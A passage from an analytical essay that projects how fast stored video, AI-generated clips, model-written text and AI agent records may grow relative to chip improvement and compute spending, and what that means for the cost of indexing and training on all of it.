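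Most such recordings would never reach a model. Stephens and colleagues left particle physics out of their main comparison because physicists discard the vast majority of their raw data soon after collecting it. Security camera owners can do the same. A program that needs little compute can detect that nothing moved between midnight and six, so nobody has to store or index the footage. The projection would fail only if storing everything became normal, for instance because self-driving cars kept their video or employers recorded every screen.

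#### AI-generated video

So far AI-generated clips have added many videos to YouTube but little footage. Even if people posted every clip they generate in 2026, the total would be about 2,300 years of video, compared with 30,000 years of ordinary uploads.

The danger comes from the growth rate of generated footage. If that footage grew 2.5-fold a year, as fast as the computing power of the AI chips sold, and people posted all of it to YouTube while other uploads stayed at 30,000 years of video annually, hardly anything would change for three years. The stock would still grow by only 17 per cent in 2029. It would then grow by 26 per cent in 2030, above the break-even rate for training, and by 71 per cent in 2032, above the break-even rate for indexing.

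This case is deliberately extreme. People throw away most of what they generate, and YouTube could limit such uploads or delete clips that nobody watches. Still, a projection based on the past few years would not show the change until about a year before it mattered.

#### Text that models write

The projection assumes that g and h are independent. That assumption fails once models generate much of the new text, because better chips then raise both.

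Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's output grew at the same rate, it rose from the 46 trillion tokens a year reported for early 2024 to about 750 trillion by early 2026, more than all the text in Google's index. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because models that need less computation generate more tokens per chip and OpenAI also uses its chips for training.

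Very little of this becomes public. If 1 per cent did, it would add 7.5 trillion tokens a year to the web, while people would add perhaps 50 trillion at the upper estimate of growth. If the machine-written part grew 2.5-fold a year, it would match the human part in early 2028. The 1 per cent is a guess, and at 0.1 per cent the date would be the middle of 2030.

Now suppose that machine-written text does come to dominate, and that it grows as fast as total computing capacity. Capacity grows because buyers spend more, at a rate s, and because each dollar buys more, at the rate h. So

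$$1 + g = (1+s)(1+h)$$

Substituting this into the rule for indexing gives (1 + s)(1 + h) ÷ (1 + h) = 1 + s, so chip improvement cancels out. The cost of reading everything grows exactly as fast as spending on chips, about 1.7-fold a year at recent rates, and stays a constant share of the industry's budget.

That share has a ceiling because reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one, at two FLOP per parameter. A model no larger than the one that wrote the text can read all of it once for no more FLOP than the writing took, and reading loses less time to memory access. The industry would always have enough compute to index its own output, but a library with a fixed budget would not.

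For training, the factor becomes (1 + s)²(1 + h), or about 4.2 a year. Better chips make training more expensive here, because they produce more text and the cost rises with the square of the amount of text. No developer could keep up with that growth for long, or would need to, because much of what a model writes repeats what it learned in training, and a developer can filter out that text or decline to collect it.

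The gap between data growth and hardware improvement may matter first for records of what AI agents do. Companies have reasons to keep and search these records, and Larini expects a billion agents to speed up the growth of data. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If the records grow at that rate, the cost of indexing new ones would triple each year, even with chips improving by 49 per cent annually.

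### Slower chips or slower spending

Which slowdown matters more depends on whether the budget is fixed. A broadcaster with a fixed archive budget relies on improvements in chips. AI companies' spending affects it only through prices, and a cut in that spending might help, since strong demand raised H100 rental prices in autumn 2026.

If text grows by 10 per cent a year, hardware improvement could slow from 49 to 10 per cent a year before such an owner's cost of indexing all text began to rise, and to 21 per cent before the cost of training on it did. For YouTube, at 11 per cent growth, the limits are 11 and 23 per cent. Hardware improved by only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, and if that rate had lasted, the costs of both indexing and training would now be rising.

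For the largest training runs, spending matters far more. Training computation has grown fivefold a year and the cost of the runs 3.5-fold, so higher spending accounts for nearly four fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale. In the interview with Filan, Sevilla similarly compared hardware gains of about 35 per cent a year with fourfold growth in computation. OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, whereas chips improving at 49 per cent a year would have increased it only 2.2-fold.

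In the default YouTube run, the projected date would move from early 2030 to mid-2031 if chips stopped improving now and spending kept growing 3.5-fold a year. It would move to 2053 if spending stopped growing and chips kept improving.

Spending can't grow that fast indefinitely. Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. The computing projection that Villalobos and colleagues used caps spending at 1 per cent of the world's economic output, or roughly a trillion dollars. If a run cost between 500 million and a billion dollars in 2026, costs would reach that cap in 2032 if they kept rising 3.5-fold a year. After that, the largest runs could grow only about as fast as chips improve and the world economy grows, and a slowdown in chip improvement would delay larger runs by decades.
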